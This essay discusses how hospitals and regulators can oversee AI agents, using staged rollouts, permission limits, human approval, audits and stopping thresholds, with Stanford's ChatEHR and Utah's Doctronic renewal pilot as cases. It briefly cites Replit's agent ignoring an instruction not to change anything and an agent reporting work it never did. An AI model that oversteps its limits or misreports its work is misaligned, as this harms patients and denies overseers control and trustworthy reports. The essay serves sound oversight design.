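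Even doctors' refusal to use a system can be a poor guide to whether it will last. Aarts (2005), in *Understanding Implementation*, followed two Dutch hospitals that bought the same order-entry software and ran it on shared computers. Doctors resisted it in both. The university hospital gave up on order entry, but at the regional hospital nurses and clerks took the system over, and it stayed. Aarts counts the regional hospital as a success because a group of staff accepted the new way of working. Yet doctors there did not authorize about 60% of the drug orders that nurses entered, although they were supposed to, and by a stricter standard of safety that was a serious warning sign.

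A project can also fail without early warning signs. Aarts, who had followed the university hospital's project from 1997, recalls that it seemed to go well at first, with no sign of the failure that came two years later. If a board sees none of the signs in the tables, that doesn't prove a launch is safe.

### How to measure the false-alarm rate

Other lists of warning signs have the same weakness. *Early Warning Signs of IT Project Failure* (Kappelman, McKeeman and Zhang, 2006) lists 12, drawn from earlier research, a panel of 19 experts and a survey of 55 project managers. Experts asked about failure will naturally name things they saw in failed projects, whether or not the same things happen in successful ones.

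Much of the research on EHRs makes the reverse mistake of studying only successes. *Facilitating Ambulatory Electronic Health Record System Implementation* (McAlearney, Sieck et al., 2013) draws on interviews at organizations chosen for their success, and *Lessons learned from implementation of computerized provider order entry* (Simon, Keohane et al., 2013) covers five Massachusetts hospitals that had installed order entry successfully. Even if all five had trained their staff well, that would not show that training made the difference, because hospitals that failed may have trained their staff just as well.

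The false-alarm rate matters a great deal because bad launches are probably a minority. Few of the studies that Bogale and colleagues reviewed found a rise in deaths, although a launch can go badly without one. In a hypothetical group of 100 launches, ten go badly, and a certain sign appears in nine of those ten. The value of the sign depends on how often it appears in the other 90:

| Good launches with the sign | All launches with the sign | Share of those that go badly |
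|---|---|---|
| 9 of 90 | 18 | 50% |
| 27 of 90 | 36 | 25% |
| 72 of 90 | 81 | 11% |

In the last row, a board learns almost nothing from seeing the sign, since 10% of all the launches go badly anyway. But someone who studied only the ten failures would find the sign in nine of them and think it very important.

To compare how often each sign appears in good and bad launches, researchers would have to choose a group of launches before anyone knew how they would turn out. They would record the first six signs a month before each launch and the other six two or three months after it. A year later, people who hadn't seen those records would judge each launch by a standard fixed in advance, such as the share of randomly checked referrals that had gone missing.

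Two small Swedish studies compared how ready staff felt for a new digital tool with how fully they adopted it. Sjöberg, Ramö Isgren and colleagues (2026), in *Associations between organizational readiness and implementation fidelity*, surveyed staff at ten labor wards about how ready they were to start using a digital record of each birth, then checked 750 of the records over the next nine months. The three wards where staff felt readiest filled in the records most fully, and the three where staff felt least ready filled them in least fully. Fagerström, Festin and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring organizational readiness for the early adoption of a digital obesity prevention*, gave a version of the same questionnaire to 83 nurses at 37 child health centers that were introducing an app for parents. How ready the nurses felt did not significantly predict how many families they signed up in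 the first 19 weeks.

Both teams correctly measured the possible warning sign first and then followed every kind of site. But fewer than a third of the labor ward staff answered the survey, and neither study measured harm. On this evidence, VA's officials were not obviously wrong to launch despite low readiness scores, but they should have repeated the readiness survey after arranging extra support.

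A study of warning signs would also need to be much larger. With 100 launches and the figures in the table's middle row, researchers could say only that the sign appears in between 21% and 41% of good launches and between 55% and nearly all of bad ones. VA's remaining launches all use the same software and could supply much of the data if VA recorded the signs at each site.

Researchers would also need to record what managers did about each sign. Otherwise, if a board noticed that half the checking staff had not been hired, delayed the launch until they were, and then had no trouble, the sign would count as a false alarm even though it had worked.

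## Safeguards and the evidence for them

A board that sees a warning sign can, without cancelling the project, test the agent for longer, release it to fewer people, take away some of its permissions or have staff check more of its work. Two American health care projects show how these safeguards work in practice. Stanford Medicine built ChatEHR, which lets doctors ask questions about a patient's record and get a written answer. Utah let a company called Doctronic use an AI agent to renew prescriptions. ChatEHR's mistakes can hurt a patient only if somebody acts on them, but Doctronic's agent is eventually meant to send most renewals to the pharmacy by itself.

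### Running the agent without using its output

A clinic can test an agent by giving it the same referrals as the staff and recording what it would have done, while the staff work as before and nobody uses its answers. The clinic then compares the agent's answers with the staff's decisions and looks into the disagreements. Hospitals could have tested Epic's first sepsis model this way.

The main cost is the time people spend comparing. The computing is cheap. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) puts the average cost of a ChatEHR question at 16 cents.

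Silent running works better for a model that produces a score than for an agent that takes 50 steps, because each of the agent's steps depends on the response to the last one. If the agent never phones the patient, the clinic can't see what it would do if she said she had moved. The clinic can make the test more realistic by having the agent fill in forms in a test copy of the clinic's software, then checking what the software saved. But no silent run shows whether staff will read the agent's work carefully once they depend on it.

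Stanford does something similar for its automations, which run a fixed instruction on many records at once, for example to find patients who might benefit from hospice care. For each automation, clinicians agree on the right answers for a set of real records. The team tests the automation against those answers, and again whenever a vendor updates the model. Results can differ widely between tasks that sound alike. In early tests, clinicians judged two-thirds of the summaries written for an ear, nose and throat clinic usable, but only one-eighth of those written for nurses at the end of a shift.

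### Releasing in stages

A readiness gate is a set of conditions that a rollout must meet before it goes further, regardless of the schedule. Between gates, only a few people use the system, so a fault that nobody predicted affects only a few patients.

ChatEHR's chat tool started with 15 users in January 2025 and had about 150 by June. Shah and colleagues then checked 447 summaries from July and found that they averaged 2.49 claims each that the patient's record did not support, such as a wrong laboratory value or events in the wrong order. In August, Stanford's leaders reviewed the pilot and approved a wider release. On September 9 the hospital opened the tool to about 7,000 doctors and other senior clinicians, with a training video that told them to verify its answers.

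Over the next three months the average was 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, so the pilot predicted performance in wider use very well. This is good evidence for starting small, but weaker evidence for the gate itself, because Shah and colleagues mention no error rate that would have made the leaders refuse. Two or three unsupported claims per summary might be acceptable in a tool whose users check the record, but would be alarming in an agent that acted on its own summaries.

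Utah's gates are more formal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | When a doctor reviews the renewal |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | After it has gone to the pharmacy |
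| Three | All later patients | Only if it falls in a monthly sample of 5% to 10% |

The agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no thresholds for passing. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the company must show "consistent safety" before moving on, but gives no number. The gates do specify how many patients the doctors must review.

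Sources disagree on how many patients' renewals doctors must review before the agent can handle every drug on the list. The signed agreement requires 250 reviews in total, but Medical Economics (2026) reports that doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The agreement has nine classes, so that would mean 2,250 reviews.

A pass mark can fail a good agent or pass a bad one, and a clinic can calculate how often each would happen before it starts. Suppose the clinic checks 300 referrals and lets the agent continue only if it has lost two or fewer. An agent that loses one referral in 200 would pass about 81% of the time, and one that loses one in 50 would pass about 6% of the time. If the clinic allowed no losses, the worse agent would almost never pass, but the better one would fail 78% of the time. Neither rule is obviously right, but choosing one in advance keeps the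 clinic from relaxing it when the results disappoint.

### Where the Utah pilot stands

Doctronic's prescription renewal service opened in January 2026. A patient verifies her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and the agent checks a national pharmacy database. It then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary from Stanford, reports that the state agreed not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against the company as long as the company keeps to the contract.

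In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, because patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. The state refused, saying a doctor was still approving every renewal before it went out. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the board's chairman said he and his colleagues had learned of the program from the news. The state says medical professionals reviewed the plan before the launch.

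Doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July. In October, Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state was adding pilots in areas such as acne care and postpartum physical therapy. The original agreement ran for 12 months and allowed one extension of up to 12 more. The service was still available in November, according to *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), a physician's blog post that cites figures journalists obtained from the state.

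Those figures cover January to September, when patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600. The company says that doctors agreed with the AI 97% of the time and that it knows of no injuries. In 13 of the renewals under review, two doctors disagreed with the AI and flagged a safety concern. If the doctors reviewed about 600 renewals, those 13 are roughly 2%. A safety concern does not mean a patient was injured, but without a pass mark nobody can tell whether 13 is too many.

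### Limiting what the agent can change

An organization can also make an agent safer by limiting what it may do. Doctronic's agent may renew only drugs on a list of 192, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. These limits prevent some of the worst mistakes without relying on a person to catch them.

Limits make an AI less convenient to use. In Utah, the AI completed only about a quarter of the requests, although some of the others may have failed for reasons unrelated to the limits, such as an unreadable photograph or a patient who gave up.

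Limits on an agent work only if software enforces them. Replit's agent ignored an instruction not to change anything, but an agent with no access to a live database can't delete it. A company that relies on backups to undo an agent's changes also has to keep them where the agent can't reach them, and practice restoring them.

A clinic can cancel a referral or reopen a form, but it can't take back a pill that a patient has swallowed. Holding each renewal for a few hours before sending it to the pharmacy would allow some time to undo a mistake. The delay would matter little to a patient with a week's supply left, but a great deal to one who has run out. Utah's list includes vitamin D, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, where a mistake can cause a serious bleed or a stroke. The agreement puts both kinds of drug through the same three phases, but it would be better to keep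 requiring a doctor's approval for blood thinners long after dropping it for vitamins.

### Human approval

Having a person approve each action is the most popular safeguard, and it has recently become more popular. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two VentureBeat surveys of companies that use agents. The share that let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, or were preparing to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. In August, 32% already allowed it, but only for low-risk agents or changes. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

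The surveys reached different groups of volunteers (140 people in August), so a month's change may partly reflect who answered. But the fall was as steep among people with the final say over AI purchases, from 88% to 61%. These companies have reason for caution, since 61% of those that test before release had seen an agent or AI feature pass its tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year.

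Automation bias weakens approval as a safeguard, because people tend to accept a computer's suggestion that they would have rejected on their own judgment or after a closer look. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed 74 studies and estimated that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured a larger effect. They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and then wrong for 12 of the next 40.

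| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Part of each gap comes from correct suggestions helping, so the table overstates the harm from wrong ones. Still, experienced specialists followed wrong advice more often than not, even while looking at the image itself. That advice was wrong 30% of the time, and a reviewer whose agent is wrong 2% of the time has much less reason to stay alert.

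A doctor who sees that the AI has approved a renewal will probably agree with it more often than one who gets only the patient's answers and decides alone, which affects how to read Utah's 97% agreement rate. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, said doctors were still involved but "the AI is still doing all the work". The reviewing doctors in the first five months also worked for the company. The state has since asked ten volunteer clinicians to review the results, and it would learn more if they decided each case before seeing what the AI did.

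There is some evidence that it helps to have people decide before they see an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think before showing it, for example by asking for their own answer. Participants liked these designs least, which matters because tired staff tend to find a way around things they dislike. Deciding first also takes up most of the time the agent was supposed to save. A clinic can't spend that time on every referral, but it might be able to for the few where a mistake would be hardest to reverse.

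*AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from Duke University (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), recommends matching human review to the risk of the task rather than requiring it for every output. It also warns that human review is not foolproof.

### Sampled audits

Once an agent works without approval, someone still needs to check a random sample of its work. Unlike complaints, a random sample includes errors that nobody noticed. At Stanford, only about 5% of users rate ChatEHR's answers, and about two-thirds of those ratings are positive, but an audit found two or more unsupported claims in half of the summaries.

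Shah and colleagues audited summaries from a tenth of all conversations by having another AI model compare each one with the patient's record. Using a model makes a large audit affordable, and comparing claims with the record is a much sounder method than asking a model whether an agent's closing message sounds convincing. But this audit checks only for statements that the record doesn't support. A summary that leaves out an allergy could pass, because every sentence in it may still be true. To find omissions, a person or a model would have to check the record for information the summary should have included.

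Small samples also miss many errors. Suppose Utah's agent reaches phase three, handles 1,000 renewals a month and gets 2% of them wrong. Doctors who reviewed 5% of the renewals would check 50 and have a 36% chance of finding no errors. If they reviewed 10%, the chance would be 13%. The state could make better use of the same doctors' time by having them review half of the blood thinner renewals and very few of the vitamin renewals.

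Audits also depend on people knowing which work the agent did. Doctronic must label its renewals so that pharmacists know they came from an AI. Duke's hospitals have added an AI flag to the form that staff use to report safety events, and a clinician who specializes in AI helps review each flagged case. Joyce and colleagues point out that patients and families often notice harm first but usually can't tell when AI was involved. Joyce and colleagues give no figures on how many more problems the flag has uncovered, and one of them works for the Duke program that runs it.

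### Deciding in advance when to stop

A stopping criterion needs a numerical threshold, a person with the authority to act on it, and a way to do the work without the agent. Utah's AI office may end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but Utah has no such threshold.

A clinic that audits 200 of its agent's referrals a month might consider a 1% loss rate acceptable and want to catch a rise to 4%. If it stops the agent whenever an audit finds five or more lost referrals, it would catch the rise in the first month about 90% of the time. It would also stop an agent with a 1% loss rate in about 5% of months, giving a 47% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

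Managers who have seen two false alarms will be tempted to ignore the third, so the first response should be mild. After five lost referrals, the agent could go back to needing human approval while somebody audits another 1,000, and be switched off only if the audit finds a problem. Some events should lead to an immediate shutdown, such as the agent reporting work it never did in a case where a patient could have died.

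The most expensive part is keeping a way to work without the tool, because the clinic has to retain people who still know how to process referrals. Joyce and colleagues recommend preparing a substitute procedure before launch, so that taking a tool offline doesn't disrupt care. Without one, the clinic may be unable to follow its own criterion for stopping the tool. VA stopped installing its new record system in more hospitals in 2023, but the hospitals that already had it kept using it because they could not easily go back.

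### What the Leapfrog test found

Most of these safeguards depend on organizations being honest about their own results. The Leapfrog Group's test of order entry is the best example of an outside check on how software performs after installation.

Hospital staff test their own electronic health record system by entering simulated patients, then entering orders for them that a doctor should never place. Many resemble orders that have injured or killed real patients. The staff record whether the software warned them or blocked each order, and the score is the percentage of dangerous orders it caught. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analyzed ten years of results from 2,314 hospitals.

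| Average share of dangerous orders caught | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks, such as allergies | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks, such as whether a drug suits the patient's laboratory results | 29.6% | 46.1% |

After a decade in which almost every hospital bought certified software, the average system in the test still let through about a third of the dangerous orders, and more than half of those that required an advanced check. If scores kept rising at the same pace, they would take about 26 more years to reach 100%. Hospitals joined the test over the years, so the scores don't come from the same group throughout.

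The test is cheap, and it checks each hospital's own configuration, which certification never did. But hospitals volunteer for it and report their own results, and a warning helps only if the doctor heeds it. It is less certain that better scores mean fewer injuries. Leung and colleagues found in 2013 that higher-scoring hospitals had fewer preventable drug injuries, but their study covered only five hospitals.

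### An equivalent test for agents

Nobody runs a test like this for AI agents in hospitals, though one could work in much the same way. A test of an agent that renews prescriptions would use simulated patients who each have a reason not to get the drug. A newly pregnant woman might ask to renew lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can harm a fetus. A man might ask to renew metformin even though his latest blood test, which he hasn't seen, shows failing kidneys. Both drugs are on Utah's list.

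The agent may not know about the blood test of the man with failing kidneys. *Nonalgorithmic* describes a critique in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by researchers who found no evidence in the public documents that Doctronic's system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. They wrote, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Under the agreement, the agent asks patients whether they have had the appropriate tests, but a patient can honestly answer yes without knowing the result.

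A test for agents would have some requirements that Leapfrog's didn't. Testers would have to run each case several times and check what reached the pharmacy's software. The cases would have to stay secret and change often. A hospital would have to repeat the test after every change of model, whereas a yearly test is often enough for an EHR.

The test should also include ordinary requests, because otherwise an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. Even a good result would not show that the agent is safe, since 50 cases are far too few to establish a low failure rate. The test would be useful mainly for catching agents that fail on well-known dangers, a third of which order entry systems still missed in 2018.

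Paying for such a test is the harder problem. Large employers backed Leapfrog and could steer patients toward hospitals that took part. Insurers could do the same for agents, but they use agents themselves to review requests from hospitals.

### Contracts and incident reports

EHR vendors knew about many faults in their products that hospitals didn't, and their contracts helped keep hospitals from finding out. In *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (2009), Koppel and Kreda described contracts that made hospitals and clinicians responsible for errors caused by the software, even when the vendor knew about the fault. Vendors reasoned that trained clinicians ought to catch the software's mistakes before they affected patients. Other clauses discouraged customers from describing defects to outsiders or showing them screenshots.

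In 2020 the federal health department barred vendors of certified EHRs from stopping customers from discussing a product's safety, security or ease of use, with limited exceptions. Vendors also may not enforce older clauses that did so. The rule does not affect hold-harmless clauses. It also covers only companies with certified health software, so a firm that sells only a referral agent can still use its contracts to stop customers from discussing the product.

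The argument for making clinicians responsible is even weaker with agents, which are meant to act without a clinician checking each action. Utah protected itself better than most hospitals did in the EHR years, because Doctronic must cover claims against the state that arise from the pilot. Patients have less protection. According to Nonalgorithmic, the company's terms of service deny that using the service creates a doctor–patient relationship, limit damages and send disputes to individual arbitration. The company does carry malpractice insurance, and its agreement with the state leaves patients' legal rights intact, so these terms may make claims harder but not impossible.

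Contracts would matter less if hospitals and vendors had to report failures. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires reports of deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices, but in 2016 Congress took most EHR functions out of the legal definition of a device. A hospital has no general federal duty to report that its record system or AI agent hurt a patient. Utah requires Doctronic to report complaints and any injuries it learns of, which is more than most hospitals must do. But a patient harmed by a bad prescription renewal will probably go to a doctor who doesn't know about Doctronic, so the company may never learn of the injury.

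### The rules in December 2026

The United States has no single rule on AI agents in health care. Joyce and colleagues describe oversight as fragmented among several federal agencies, with states adding their own laws, and note that many administrative tools fall outside federal regulation. That usually includes agents that book appointments or submit insurance forms, although a lost referral can hurt a patient as badly as the wrong drug.

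**The FDA.** The 2016 law exempts software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinicians can review the reasons for its advice and don't have to rely mainly on it. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. An agent that renews a prescription with no clinician involved can hardly meet the review condition. But the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah, and that Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the agency's permission. The company regards its service as the practice of medicine, which states regulate.

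**Transparency.** A federal rule that took effect in 2025 required vendors of certified EHRs to give users basic facts about the predictive tools they supply, such as what data the vendor trained them on and how it tested them. By the end of that year, the health department had proposed dropping the requirement. A hospital that wants this information should require it in the contract, along with notice of every change to the model.

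In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. It advises hospitals to set up oversight, monitor their tools, train staff and report AI safety events confidentially. The guidance covers much the same topics as this section, but it is voluntary, and hospitals don't lose their accreditation for ignoring it.

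**The European Union.** The EU's AI Act goes furthest. An organization that uses a "high-risk" system must put competent people in charge of overseeing it, monitor it and keep its logs. If the organization has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. The law also requires overseers to be aware of automation bias. But these duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), from the National Law Review, reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

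For now, a hospital in the United States or Europe that deploys an agent early will mostly answer to its own board, and to a court if something goes wrong.

### What waiting costs patients

Every safeguard here delays the benefit of a good agent, and people get hurt in the meantime. Doctronic told the state in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. A patient in one of those areas who can't get an appointment may stop taking her blood pressure drug.

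The old process is also less careful than its defenders suggest. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), doctors often approve prescription renewals from a queue, with little review of each patient's recent tests or changes in health, though precise national figures are limited. If this is right, some of the dangers that worry the licensing board already exist, and the AI should be compared with a busy doctor clicking through a list.

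This is a strong argument against waiting for a perfect agent, but a weak one against testing. Suppose a clinic sends out 10,000 referrals a year and its staff lose 2% of them. A new agent might lose 1%, or it might lose 4%. If the clinic launches at once and takes six months to find out which, a good agent saves 50 referrals in that time and a bad one loses an extra 100. Launching at once is therefore better than waiting six months if the chance of a bad agent is below one in three.

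The clinic could instead run the agent silently for one month, on about 830 referrals. A good agent would lose about 8 of them and a bad one about 33, so the clinic would know which it had. The month's delay would mean 8 more lost referrals if the agent is good and 100 fewer if it is bad. Testing first is the better choice unless the clinic is more than 92% sure that the agent is good, and few clinics have the evidence to be that sure.

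The figures are invented, and a clinic that noticed a bad agent within a week would have less to gain from testing first. But a short test usually harms patients much less than a long delay does. Slow approval that produces no evidence does hurt them, for example when a committee meets for six months without trying the agent on a single old referral.

The same reasoning partly supports Utah's refusal to suspend its pilot in April. A doctor was still approving every renewal, so suspending the pilot would have taken a service away from patients and removed little risk. The state was also gathering evidence it could not have got otherwise. The case for continuing is much weaker in phase two, when prescriptions start to reach patients before a doctor has reviewed them.
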